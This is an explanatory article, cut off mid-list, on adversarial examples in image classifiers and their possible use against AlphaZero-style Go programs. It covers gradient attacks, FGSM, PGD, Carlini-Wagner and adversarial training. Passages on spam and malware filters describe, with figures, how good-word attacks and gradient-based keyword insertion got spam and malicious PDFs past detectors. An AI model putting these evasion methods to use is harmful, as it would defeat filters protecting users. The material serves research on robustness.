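# Adversarial examples in neural networks, and whether the methods that make them work on board games

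## What an adversarial example is, and how a network reads a game position

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose, usually by very little, so that a neural network gets it wrong although the right answer has not changed. The best-known cases are photographs. In 2013 researchers found that they could make a network mislabel a picture it had labelled correctly by computing a faint pattern of noise and adding it to the picture, which still looked the same to a person. Others have since found similar failures in networks that process text, sound and computer files or play games.

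A Go position cannot be changed by a tiny amount, the way an image can by making a pixel slightly brighter. Each point on the board either holds a stone or does not, and any change must leave a legal position. The networks inside the strongest Go programs descend from image recognition, however, so they might still share its weaknesses.

### Classifiers, loss and gradient

Most early attacks targeted classifiers. A classifier takes a list of numbers x and returns a probability for each label in a fixed set. For a greyscale photograph, these numbers are the brightnesses of the pixels. The network combines them using many adjustable numbers called weights, and training is the process of finding good weights.

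Training needs a measure of how wrong the network's output is, called the loss. A common choice is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gave the correct label. For a picture of a cat, the loss is about 0.1 if the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.9, and about 2.3 if it gives 0.1. The training program calculates how fast the loss would change if each weight increased, then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

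Attackers use the same calculation, but they hold the weights fixed and calculate how fast the loss changes as each entry of the *input* increases. The result is the gradient with respect to the input, which has one number for each entry of x. For example, suppose an image of three pixels has gradient (2, −1, 0.5). Brightening the first pixel by 0.1 and darkening the second by 0.1 raises the loss by roughly 2 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.1 = 0.3. Brightening both by 0.1 raises it by only about 0.1, because the two effects partly cancel. These estimates are good for small changes and get worse for larger ones.

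### The attacker's problem

Let f be the network and x an input whose correct label y the network finds. Around x the attacker draws a perturbation set B(x), which contains every altered input that counts as fair. The problem is then:

find x′ in B(x) such that f(x′) ≠ y, where y is still the correct label of x′.

In practice, attackers often look for the member of B(x) with the highest loss and check whether the label has changed. *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), which applies the idea to Go, likewise defines a reasonable set and then designs an algorithm to find a failure inside it. The choice of set matters because, with no limit on the changes, anyone can turn a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog, and a network that then labels it "dog" has made no mistake. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies these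 attacks as evasion attacks, which alter the inputs of a trained network, as distinct from poisoning attacks, which tamper with training.

For images, researchers usually assume that if the change from x to x′ is small enough, a person will see the same thing in both. They commonly measure the size of the change with one of three norms. L-infinity is the largest change to any single entry, L2 is the straight-line distance between x and x′ (the square root of the sum of the squared changes), and L0 is the number of entries that changed.

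| Change | L-infinity | L2 | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four pixels, each brighter by 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 4 |
| One pixel brighter by 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1 |
| One board entry switched from 0 to 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Nine board entries switched from 0 to 1 | 1 | 3 | 9 |

Which of the two pixel changes is smaller depends on the norm. An L-infinity limit of 0.1 allows the faint change to four pixels but not the strong change to one, while an L0 limit of 1 allows only the strong change. On an array of zeros and ones, every change has an L-infinity size of exactly 1, and its L2 size is the square root of its L0 size, so these norms can distinguish changes only by the number of entries changed.

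### What the attacker can see

With white-box access, attackers have the network's weights and can compute the gradient exactly. With gray-box access, they can run the network on any input and read its outputs, but cannot see the weights. With black-box access, they see only the complete system's final output, which for a game program is the moves it plays.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, use "gray-box" in this sense, and point out that anybody who can run a copy of a program has at least that much access. NIST defines the term differently. Its gray-box attacks cover everything between full and minimal knowledge (an attacker might know the network's architecture but not its weights), and it counts someone who can only query a model as a black-box attacker. The same experiment can therefore be called gray-box or black-box, depending on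 the definition. White-box attacks assume the attacker knows a lot, as NIST concedes, but they test a system against the worst case.

### The rules of Go that matter here

In Go, Black and White take turns on a grid of 19 by 19 points. The board starts empty, and Black plays first. On each turn a player either passes or puts one stone on an empty point. Stones never move. Stones of one colour that touch along the grid lines form a string, and the empty points next to a string are its liberties. According to the American Go Association's rules, a single stone in the middle of an empty board has four liberties. A player who fills the last liberty of an enemy string captures the string and removes it from the board.

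In *The game of Go*, Tromp and Taylor set out a very short version of the rules that suits computers. Two passes in a row end the game. Each player then scores one point for each of their stones on the board and one for each empty intersection in their territory. An empty intersection is a player's territory if paths from it along empty intersections lead only to that player's stones. White usually gets a few extra points, called komi, to make up for moving second.

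Before counting, human players agree which stones are bound to be captured and remove them. The unmodified Tromp-Taylor rules omit this step. Without it, even one such white stone inside a black enclosure connects the empty points around it to both colours, and Black scores nothing for those points unless it captures the stone first. A program that plays by these rules can therefore lose a game it was winning by passing too early.

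Finally, no move may recreate an earlier arrangement of the whole board. Without this rule, two players could take and retake the same stone forever. The legal moves therefore depend on earlier positions as well as the current one.

### Policy, value and tree search

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) described AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned Go by playing against itself. Its single network has two outputs. The policy output is a list of 362 probabilities, one for each point on the board and one for passing. The value output is a number between −1 and 1 that estimates the result for the player to move. Adding one and halving the sum gives a number that can be read as that player's chance of winning. A successor, AlphaZero, applied nearly the same method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess), and most of the programs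 that researchers later attacked follow AlphaZero's design.

For a single position the training loss is

l = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

Here v is the value output and z is the actual result of the game, +1 or −1. The sum runs over moves a, where p(a) is the policy output and π(a) is the probability that the program's search gave to the move. The last term keeps the weights θ small. The middle term is the classifier's loss again, with moves as labels, so a policy network is a classifier with 362 labels and, like any other, has a gradient with respect to its input. Its labels are less reliable than those of photographs, because π and z come from the program's own play and may be wrong. Nobody knows the true value of most Go positions, so experimenters have to use the evaluation of a stronger program, an examiner, instead.

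AlphaGo Zero does not simply play the move with the highest policy probability. It runs a tree search, which looks ahead one visit at a time:

1. Starting from the current position, the search walks down the tree of continuations it has already built. At each position it takes the move with the highest Q + U. Q is the average value found so far after that move. U is a bonus, c·P·√n / (1 + N), where P is the policy probability of the move, N the number of visits to it, n the number of visits to all moves from that position, and c a constant.
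2. On reaching a position that is not yet in the tree, it runs the network there once and stores the policy output for later visits.
3. It carries the value output back up the path and updates every average on the way.

When the search ends, the program plays the move with the most visits, at least in serious games. *Reinforcement Learning*, a 2024 survey that uses AlphaZero as its example, explains that the policy limits the breadth of the search and the value limits its depth, since the search can stop at a position without playing the game out.

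Because the bonus U depends on the probability the policy gives a move, an attacker who makes the policy underrate the winning move can delay the search from trying it. Suppose c is 1, the policy gives move A a probability of 0.6 and move B only 0.01, and the average for A stays at 0.3 while an unvisited move starts at 0. The search then does not try B until it has spent about 1,000 visits, even if B is the winning move. Lan and colleagues found this problem in KataGo, a strong open-source Go program. In one altered position, KataGo had still not found the right move after 50 visits because the policy gave it too low a probability.

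Search still makes the program much stronger. On the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games, the AlphaGo Zero network rated 3,055 without search, close to the 3,144 of the AlphaGo version that beat the European champion in 2015. With search and five seconds a move, AlphaGo Zero rated 5,185.

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) gives a reason to think that search also corrects the network's mistakes. The search averages the network's evaluations over many positions, so errors in different positions tend to cancel. The older alpha-beta method used in chess programs assumes best play by both sides and so carries the largest error to the top of the tree. The argument is plausible when errors are scattered, but weaker if one feature of the board misleads the network in the same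 way in every position below a move, because those errors don't cancel.

### The board as an array of numbers

The input to AlphaGo Zero's network is a stack of 17 planes, each with 19 by 19 entries, or 6,137 numbers in all. Eight planes show the stones of the player to move, one for the current position and one for each of the seven before it. An entry is 1 if that player has a stone at that point and 0 otherwise. Eight more planes do the same for the opponent. The last plane is all 1s if Black is to move and all 0s if White is. The input includes past positions because the rules forbid repeating earlier positions, and the colour plane because komi does not show on the board.

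A colour photograph is also a stack of planes, one each for red, green and blue. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues took their network's architecture from the best image recognition of the time, and its layers slide small filters across the board as they would across an image. AlphaZero's input for chess is also a stack of planes, but it has 119 of them, each 8 by 8. There is a plane for each type of piece, and others record information such as castling rights and repetitions.

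The entries of a board position constrain one another much more tightly than the pixels of a photograph do. No point can hold both a black and a white stone. If one filled the two planes for the present position with random zeros and ones, the chance of satisfying this condition alone would be about one in 10^45. Every string must also have a liberty, and each position in the history must follow from the one before by a single move or a pass.

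So an attacker usually cannot add a stone by switching just one entry. If the stone appears only in the plane for the present position, the history shows two stones arriving in one turn. To make the stone seem to have been there throughout the history, the attacker has to switch eight entries and check that the added stone does not take some string's last liberty. Playing an ordinary move changes far more entries, because it becomes the other player's turn. The two sets of stone planes trade places, and all 361 entries of the colour plane flip. The number of changed entries is therefore a poor measure of how much the position has changed, and Lan and colleagues count added moves instead.

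Gradients are also harder to use on board games. Image data have what NIST calls "the advantage of a continuous domain", so attackers can follow the gradient in arbitrarily small steps. On a Go board, a small step would add a fraction of a stone, such as 0.03. The network will still return a policy and a value for such an array, but the array doesn't represent a position, so there is no correct answer for the network to miss and the array cannot be an adversarial example.

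### Legal positions and sensible ones

Each of the 361 points on a Go board can be black, white or empty, which gives 3^361 arrangements, or about 1.74 × 10^172 according to MathWorld. An arrangement is legal if every string of connected stones has a liberty (an adjacent empty point), and roughly 1.2% meet this condition. Play can in principle reach every legal arrangement. In *Possible # of legal positions*, a thread on a Go forum, Dusk Eagle explains that Black can place all the black stones while White passes every turn, and then White can place all the white stones while Black passes.

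No sensible game goes like that, and the unusual play shows up in the input of a network that takes in the last eight positions. The network's training examples come from games in which a search chose the moves. AlphaGo Zero's training deliberately added some variety by mixing random noise into the policy at the start of each search and choosing more randomly in the first 30 moves, but the search could still reject bad moves. The great majority of legal positions are unlike any the network has trained on.

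People disagree about whether a mistake is excusable when the position is unlikely to arise in real play. Wang and colleagues call the altered positions of Lan and colleagues unrealistic, because the move history implies that the program itself had just chosen a seemingly poor move. Lan and colleagues argue that a human can play decently from any legal position, and that a program that has generalised well enough should be able to do the same. Both views can be right. A blunder in a strange but legal position shows a gap in what the network has learned, but the program will lose games because of it only if an opponent can bring such a position about.

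## How computed noise was found to fool image classifiers, 2004 to 2014

Researchers first studied attacks of this kind on email spam filters. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of this research, dates the field's beginning to 2004, ten years earlier than many papers on image networks assume. Spammers were already trying to evade filters by misspelling suspicious words or padding their messages with harmless ones. A word is either in a message or it isn't, so spammers couldn't make arbitrarily small changes, and someone altering a Go position faces much the same restriction.

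### Choosing words to get past a spam filter

In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues attacked naive Bayes, then the standard type of spam filter. Naive Bayes gives each word a weight, log(P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate)), which is positive for words more common in spam and negative for words more common in legitimate mail. It adds up the weights of the words in a message and blocks the message if the total exceeds a threshold.

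Dalvi and colleagues assigned a penalty to every change the spammer could make and looked for the set of changes with the smallest total penalty that brought the message's score below the threshold. In general this is an integer program, an optimisation problem in which the spammer either makes each change or does not. If the spammer can only add words and every word has the same penalty, the solution is to add the word with the most negative weight, then the next, and so on. When the spammer could add up to 20 words, the filter missed all 481 spam messages in a test collection. Without the attack it had missed between 94 and 165, depending on how strongly it was set to avoid blocking legitimate mail.

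That spammer knew the filter's weights. A year later, Lowd and Meek studied attacks made without that knowledge in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*. Adding random dictionary words backfired, because so much spam already contained them that they made a message look more like spam. Words that were much more common in news reports or online discussions than in spam worked far better. Adding about 110 to 150 of them, depending on the filter, was enough to get half of the blocked spam through.

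A spammer who could send test messages did even better. Lowd and Meek started with a legitimate message and turned it into spam one word at a time until the filter blocked it. The last two versions differed by a single word, so both were close to the threshold. They then added each dictionary word in turn to the blocked version, and any word that got it through was a good word. A longer variant also ranked the words by weight. After about 62,000 test messages, 29 words got half of the blocked spam past naive Bayes. Against a maximum entropy filter, nine words were enough after about 69,000 messages. The maximum entropy filter was more accurate on ordinary mail, but it gave some words much larger weights, which made those words more useful to a spammer.

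### Following the gradient

These filters were linear, meaning each word moved the score by a fixed amount, whatever else the message contained. Some researchers hoped that non-linear classifiers would be safer. Biggio and Roli recall one such classifier, a detector of malicious PDF files that Šrndić and Laskov described in 2013. The most aggressive attack its makers could think of succeeded on only 0.025% of files. They credited the detector's complicated non-linear transformation, which they thought was hard to invert. But they had designed the attack for linear classifiers, so its failure was little evidence that a better attack would also fail.

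Biggio, Corona and colleagues, in *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time*, a 2013 conference paper that they put online in 2017, supplied the better attack. An attacker does not need to invert the transformation, because the gradient shows which way to move. Let g(x) be the classifier's score, positive for malicious files, and let x⁰ be the original file. The attack looks for the x with the lowest g(x) among those within a distance d_max of x⁰:

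1. Compute the gradient of g at the current x.
2. Move x a fixed distance in the direction that lowers g fastest.
3. If x is now farther than d_max from x⁰, bring it back to the edge of the permitted region.
4. Repeat until the score stops falling.

The descent can get stuck where there was no training data and the classifier's score is nearly flat. Biggio and colleagues therefore added an optional "mimicry" term that pulls x towards known legitimate examples. They demonstrated the effect on MNIST, a standard collection of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits, by altering a 3 so that a linear classifier labelled it a 7. The total change in brightness was limited to the equivalent of turning about 20 pixels from black to white. Without the mimicry term, the classifier reliably labelled the altered digit a 7 although it looked only faintly like one. Adding the term produced a visible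 blend of 3 and 7, so labelling it a 7 is less clearly a mistake.

The attack on PDF files is closer to the problem of board games. The detector counted how often about 100 keywords occurred in a file. Removing a keyword could break the file, but adding one was easy, so the attacker could only raise the counts, and only by whole numbers. Where the gradient points to an impossible input, Biggio and colleagues suggest choosing the permitted neighbour that lowers the score and whose change best matches the gradient's direction. A linear detector almost always failed after 5 to 10 added keywords. Neural networks resisted plain gradient descent better, because their scores were so flat for many malicious files that the descent could hardly start. Mimicry largely removed this obstacle, so the networks were still easy to fool. Research on evading malware detectors has continued since, as *Effectiveness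 of Adversarial Benign and Malware Examples in Evasion and Poisoning Attacks* (2025) describes.

Biggio and colleagues also attacked detectors without using their weights. They labelled 100 files with the target detector's outputs, trained a substitute classifier on them and altered files to fool the substitute. These files fooled the original detector almost as often as files computed against it directly. Biggio and Roli call this the first experiment to show transfer, at least between classifiers of the same type trained on different data.

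### The smallest change that alters a label

At the end of 2013 a team led by Christian Szegedy of Google came across the same weakness in deep image networks. Biggio and Roli explain that the team wanted to understand what such networks learn, so they searched for the smallest change to a picture that would give it a different label. They expected the background or the shape of the object to change visibly, but the changes were almost impossible to see. Their paper, *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks*, presented this as a curiosity. Szegedy recalled in an interview, Scale AI's *Christian Szegedy*, that he had had the examples "lying in my drawer".

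For an image x with pixel values between 0 and 1, and a wrong label l chosen in advance, Szegedy and colleagues set this problem:

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l, with every entry of x + r between 0 and 1.

Here r is the perturbation and ‖r‖₂ is its L2 size. The condition f(x + r) = l is awkward to handle directly, because a label either changes or does not and so has no useful gradient. They replaced it with a penalty:

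minimise c·‖r‖ + loss(x + r, l), with the same limits on the pixels.

The loss is low when the network gives label l a high probability, and the constant c sets how much weight is given to keeping the change to the picture small. If c is too high, the picture may keep its old label, and if it is too low, the change can be larger than necessary. The attack therefore solves the problem for a series of values of c to find the smallest change that still produces label l. For each value it uses L-BFGS, a standard optimisation method that estimates the function's curvature from recent gradients to choose better steps than it could from the current gradient alone. The result is approximate, because the loss of a deep network has many local minima and the search may settle in a poor one.

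Szegedy and colleagues tried the attack on networks trained on three kinds of data, and it worked on all of them. For MNIST they trained several small networks. For photographs they used AlexNet, which had won the 2012 contest on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. For YouTube video they used a network with about a billion weights that had learned from some 10 million frames without labels, with a car detector added on top.

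"Intriguing properties of neural networks" reports the size of a change as its root-mean-square value per pixel, which is the L2 size divided by the square root of the number of pixels. For AlexNet, the average over 64 pictures was about 0.0065, or less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. Changes too faint to notice made the network label a row of different pictures, including a school bus, as ostriches. The MNIST digits needed larger changes, averaging 0.058 and 0.065 (roughly 15 to 17 brightness steps) for two networks with about 1.6% error on normal digits.

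Before this, researchers had good reason to think that networks behaved smoothly around images they classified correctly. A small perturbation does not turn one object into another, and a network that labeled new photographs well seemed to have learned this. Random tests supported the belief. When Szegedy and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to MNIST digits, the digits became hard to read, but a network still classified 51% of them correctly. Computed noise with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero. A network can therefore be stable in nearly every random direction and still fail in the direction an attacker computes.

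Nothing in the networks' design prevented a small change to an image from having a large effect on the output. Szegedy and colleagues calculated an upper bound on how much each layer of AlexNet could magnify a change in its input. The bound was 2.75 for the first layer and 10 for the second, and multiplying the bounds for all the layers gives a bound for the whole network. A small enough bound would have ruled out harmful small changes, though a large one does not prove that they exist.

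### Transfer between networks

Image changes computed from one network's weights might fool only that network. To check, Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training data in half. They trained network A on one half, network B on the same half but with different layer sizes, and network C on the other half with A's design. All three misclassified about 2% of normal test digits. The researchers then altered digits to fool A and tested all three networks on them.

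| Input | Errors by A | Errors by B (other layer sizes) | Errors by C (other training data) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest changes that fool A (average size 0.062) | 100% | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| The same changes, enlarged to size 0.1 | 100% | 98% | 43% |
| Random noise of size 0.1 | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.7% |

The smallest changes transfer only weakly to B and C, because they are just large enough to push a digit across A's boundary between two labels, and B's and C's boundaries lie in slightly different places. Enlarging the changes by about 60% pushes most of the digits across B's boundary and many across C's, while random noise of the same size has almost no effect on any of the networks. The three networks must therefore be vulnerable to changes in some of the same directions, even though C was trained on none of A's images.

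Biggio and Roli conclude that the smallest change that fools a network is a good measure of its sensitivity. They add that a real attacker has no reason to stop there, and will use the largest change permitted to make the network as confident as possible in the wrong answer.

### The argument from linearity

Szegedy and colleagues suspected that the networks failed because they were highly non-linear, and that adversarial examples lay in tiny pockets near almost every image. A year later, in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued nearly the opposite, that the networks failed because they were too linear.

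Their argument begins with a classifier that has no hidden layers. Its score is w·x, the sum of each input multiplied by its weight. Adding a perturbation η changes the score by w·η. If no entry may change by more than ε, the attacker raises the score most by moving every entry by ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative. The score then rises by ε·m·n, where n is the number of inputs and m is the average absolute value of the weights. The effect on the score therefore grows with n, even though the L-infinity size of the change stays at ε.

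Suppose there are 1,000 inputs, every weight is 0.1 or −0.1, and the attacker may change each input by 0.01. Each change shifts the score by 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. If the signs of the noise match the signs of the weights, the shifts add up to 1.0. If the signs are random, most of the shifts cancel, and the typical total is 0.001 × √1,000, or about 0.03. Both kinds of noise have the same size under all three norms: 0.01 in L-infinity, about 0.32 in L2 and 1,000 in L0. If a score of 0.5 corresponds to a 62% probability for the right label, subtracting the matched noise can lower the probability to 38%, while random noise typically changes it by less than one percentage point. A shift of 1.0 from random noise would be more than 30 standard deviations from the average. An attacker therefore has to compute the noise, or borrow noise computed for a similar network.

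The gap between matched and random noise widens as the number of inputs grows. With 10,000 inputs and weights of the same size, matched noise shifts the score by 10 and random noise shifts it by 0.1. If training instead made each weight ten times smaller when the number of inputs grew tenfold, matched noise would still shift the score by only 1.0, but that would also be 100 times the shift from random noise.

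The same arithmetic applies when an attacker can only switch entries from 0 to 1. Each switch then moves the score by 0.1, so ten well-chosen switches move it as far as a thousand tiny changes. Ten random switches would typically move it by about 0.3. In this example, computed switches are therefore about three times as effective as random ones, whereas computed faint noise was about thirty times as effective as random noise. Unequal weights help an attacker who can find the largest, which is how nine words could get half of the blocked spam past a filter. An attack on discrete inputs thus depends on finding a few entries with large effects, since it cannot add up tiny effects from all of them.

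### The fast gradient sign method

Deep networks are not linear as a whole, but designers build them largely from linear parts because those are easier to train. A common unit, the ReLU, passes positive numbers through unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Goodfellow and colleagues reasoned that an attack designed for a linear classifier should therefore damage deep networks too. They replaced the weights with the gradient of the loss and took a single step:

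x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

J is the loss, θ the network's weights and y the correct label. The sign function reduces each gradient entry to +1 or −1. For example, an image of three pixels with gradient (2, −1, 0.5) and ε = 0.1 changes by (0.1, −0.1, 0.1), which raises the loss by roughly 0.35. The third pixel changes as much as the first, although it affects the loss only a quarter as much, because the L-infinity limit applies to each pixel separately. The fast gradient sign method needs one gradient calculation per image, while L-BFGS needs many.

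Their best-known example is a photograph of a panda. GoogLeNet, an image network built at Google, labelled the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After a single step with ε = 0.007, it labelled the picture "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. Goodfellow explains in *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples* that the noise is too faint to alter the 8-bit version of the picture used for publication. It exists only in the more precise numbers that enter the network, so saving the altered panda as an 8-bit picture would erase the attack. The panda is good evidence of how sensitive the network was, but this change would be useless to someone who could only submit image files.

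The tests on whole datasets used larger steps.

| Classifier | Images and ε | Errors on altered images | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax (linear, no hidden layers) | MNIST, 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST, 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs), 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |
| Radial basis function network | MNIST, 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |

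The maxout network, a deep network made of piecewise linear units, gets only about 1% of normal MNIST digits wrong. A step of 0.25 is a quarter of the range from black to white, so people can see the change, but they can still read the digits. Goodfellow and colleagues justify the step size by arguing that MNIST pixels are essentially binary, ink or no ink, so a change of less than half the range should not turn one into the other. This argument does not apply to a Go board, where any change to an entry switches it from one value to the other.

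The last row of the table also supports the linear explanation. A radial basis function network responds strongly only near patterns it has stored, so it cannot become more confident as an input moves away from them. The attack still fooled it more than half the time, but its confidence in the wrong answers was close to zero. Such networks generalise poorly, however, and attempts to build deep versions that resisted the attack failed because those versions could not fit the training data well.

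Goodfellow and colleagues also tried to protect the maxout network by training it on digits with ±ε added to each pixel at random, but its error rate under attack was still 86.2%, hardly better than before. Training it on adversarial examples reduced the error rate to 17.9%, though only against the same one-step attack, and stronger attacks soon followed.

The linear account would also explain why adversarial examples transfer from one network to another. If the effect depends on the direction of the change, adversarial examples fill broad regions rather than tiny pockets. Goodfellow and colleagues checked this by moving a digit along the computed direction, and the network kept giving the wrong label over a wide range of step sizes. A direction computed for one network will then also cause errors in another if the two have learned roughly similar weights, as networks trained for the same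 task tend to. If the account is right, the networks should also often agree on the wrong label. Among digits that both the maxout network and the linear softmax classifier got wrong, the two gave the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. The maxout and radial basis function networks did so on 54.3% of the digits that both got wrong. Goodfellow and colleagues accept that linearity does not explain every shared mistake.

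A ReLU network divides the space of possible images into regions and is exactly linear inside each one. If the linear explanation held strictly, an image and its altered version would lie in the same region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that they do not, and that the path between them crosses more boundaries than a path in a random direction. This refutes the strict version of the explanation but is weaker evidence against an approximate one, since a path can cross many boundaries while the slope changes little at each. A classifier with no hidden layers is exactly linear, so the fast gradient sign method finds the worst possible change. When the task was telling 3s from 7s, the method raised such a classifier's error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

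## Stronger attacks and failed defences on images, 2015 to the present

The fast gradient sign method takes a single step, which is the worst possible change only if the network is linear. In a deep network the gradient changes as the image changes, so an attacker can do more damage by taking small steps and recomputing the gradient after each one. These attacks broke most of the defences that had withstood a single step. Researchers then had to work out which defences made a network more robust and which only hindered a particular attack.

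### Projected gradient descent

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio introduced an attack with repeated steps in 2016. A year later Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran it from random starting points and argued that it was about the strongest attack that gradients allow. The method is projected gradient descent, or PGD. (The "descent" is on the negative of the loss, so the loss itself goes up.) With an L-infinity limit of ε and a step size of α, it works like this:

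1. Start at a random point in the perturbation set, by changing every pixel by a random amount of at most ε.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image and move every pixel by α, up where the gradient is positive and down where it is negative.
3. Project back into the perturbation set. If a pixel is now more than ε from its original value, return it to the nearest permitted value.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.
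5. Restart from another random point, and keep the result with the highest loss.

Steps 2 and 3 together are

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

where Π is the projection, L the loss, θ the weights and y the correct label.

In a two-pixel example, both pixels are at 0.5, with ε = 0.1 and α = 0.06. Changing the pixels by u and v raises the loss by 3u + v − 20uv, so the gradient is (3 − 20v, 1 − 20u). The attack starts at the original image to keep the arithmetic short.

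- Step one: the gradient is (3, 1), so both pixels go up to 0.56. Both are within the limit and the projection changes nothing. The loss has risen by 0.168.
- Step two: the gradient is now (1.8, −0.2), so brightening the second pixel further would lower the loss. The attack moves the first pixel up to 0.62 and the second back down to 0.50. The projection returns the first pixel to 0.60. The loss has risen by 0.30.

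The fast gradient sign method would have moved both pixels straight to 0.60, where the loss is only 0.20 higher than at the start. Two more steps of PGD reach (0.60, 0.40), where the loss is 0.40 higher, the largest increase in the perturbation set.

The restarts are needed because a real network's loss has many local maxima. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended far apart, but their final losses were nearly the same. They conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better. They acknowledged that there could still be rare, isolated points with much higher loss that gradients seldom lead to.

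### How Carlini and Wagner defeated defensive distillation

In 2016 the most promising defence was defensive distillation, by Papernot and colleagues. It works on the last layer of the network. That layer gives each label a score, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities:

softmax(z)ᵢ = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T)

The temperature T is normally 1, and a higher value makes the probabilities more even. Defensive distillation trains a network at a high temperature, such as 100, and uses it to relabel the training images. The new labels are probabilities, for example 80% "seven" and 20% "one". A second network of the same size is trained on these labels at the same temperature, then used with T set back to 1.

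Defensive distillation cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. In July 2016, *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016) reported that it also stopped the fast gradient sign method. The same month, *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) reported that a slightly modified version of an existing attack produced the attacker's chosen label on 96.4% of MNIST digits, changing 4.7% of the pixels on average.

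Their longer paper explains what had gone wrong. A network trained at a temperature of 100 learns logits about 100 times larger than usual, to make up for being divided by 100. The logits stay that large when the temperature goes back to 1. If the correct label's logit used to be 5 higher than another label's, it is now 500 higher, and the other label's probability is about e^(−500), or 10^(−217). That is too small for a 32-bit number, so the computer rounds both the probability and the gradient to zero, and the attack has no direction to follow. Adversarial examples still existed, about as close to the original images as before.

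Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, avoided the problem by working with the logits directly. For an image x and a chosen wrong label t, their L2 attack solves

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ), with every pixel of x + δ between 0 and 1

f(x′) = max( maxᵢ≠ₜ Z(x′)ᵢ − Z(x′)ₜ , −κ )

Here δ is the perturbation and Z(x′)ᵢ is the logit of label i. The function f measures how far t is behind the leading label. If "cat" has a logit of 5 and the target "dog" has 3, f is 2, and it falls to 0 when the two logits are equal. With κ = 0, f cannot fall further, so after that only a smaller perturbation improves the total. A larger κ requires the wrong label to lead, which takes a larger perturbation but helps the example transfer to other networks. The attack uses binary search to look for the smallest constant c that still produces label t.

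Szegedy and colleagues had used the ordinary loss in place of f. Carlini and Wagner compared seven candidates for f and found that the choice matters a great deal. The gradient of a probability is tiny near the original image, where the network is confident, and roughly half a million times larger near the adversarial example. A c large enough to move the image away from the original is therefore far too large near the adversarial example, and the attack overshoots. The logits change much more evenly between the two images, so a single c works throughout.

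The attack succeeded on every image tried, with or without distillation. Turning one pixel from black to white counts as an L2 change of 1. For a randomly chosen target label, the average change on MNIST was 1.76 for ordinary networks and 2.2 for distilled ones. On the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10, the averages were 0.33 and 0.60. Distillation made the networks slightly more robust, but far less than the fall from 95% to 0.5% had suggested.

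Carlini and Wagner also built an attack for the L0 norm, which counts changed pixels and is the measure closest to counting stones on a board. Gradient descent cannot minimise a count directly, so the attack runs the L2 attack repeatedly. The first run can change any pixel. After each successful run, it excludes the pixel that contributed least, and it stops when the L2 attack fails. On MNIST it needed to change an average of 16 of the 784 pixels to reach a random target label. On ImageNet photographs it needed to change 48 of about 89,000 to produce any wrong label. The changed pixels in the digits were visible, unlike most of the L2 changes.

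Carlini and Wagner also made sure that their results could be saved as image files, which store brightness in whole numbers. Most earlier attacks had ignored this restriction. Rounding rarely spoiled a fast gradient sign attack that changed each pixel by 0.1, but Carlini and Wagner's changes were often much smaller. They rounded every pixel value and, if that spoiled the attack, repaired it by changing one value at a time. On ImageNet, they could give a picture any label they chose by changing only the lowest bit of each pixel value.

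An attacker outside the laboratory may control only what stands in front of a camera. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio tested this in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2016), which Carlini and Wagner cite as a reason to take the threat to self-driving cars seriously. They printed altered ImageNet pictures, photographed the prints with a phone, cropped the photographs automatically and gave them to an image network. They did the same with unaltered pictures to measure how many errors printing and photography caused on their own. A large share of the altered pictures still fooled the network. Pictures altered in one step survived the process better than those altered in many small steps, probably because the many-step attack relies on finer patterns, which printing and photography blur.

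### Adversarial training against PGD

Goodfellow and colleagues had trained a network on one-step adversarial examples, with good results only against the same one-step attack. Mądry and colleagues asked what training should aim for in the first place. Their answer was a single formula:

minimise over θ: E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

S is the set of permitted perturbations and E is the average over images and their labels. The attacker looks for the permitted change to each image that produces the highest loss (the inner maximum), and the trainer looks for weights that keep that loss low (the outer minimum). If the resulting loss were close to zero, no permitted change would fool the network, whatever method the attacker used.

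Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly, so Mądry and colleagues approximate it with PGD. For each batch of training images, the procedure is:

1. Run PGD against the network as it currently stands, to get an altered version of each image.
2. Compute the loss on the altered images with their original, correct labels.
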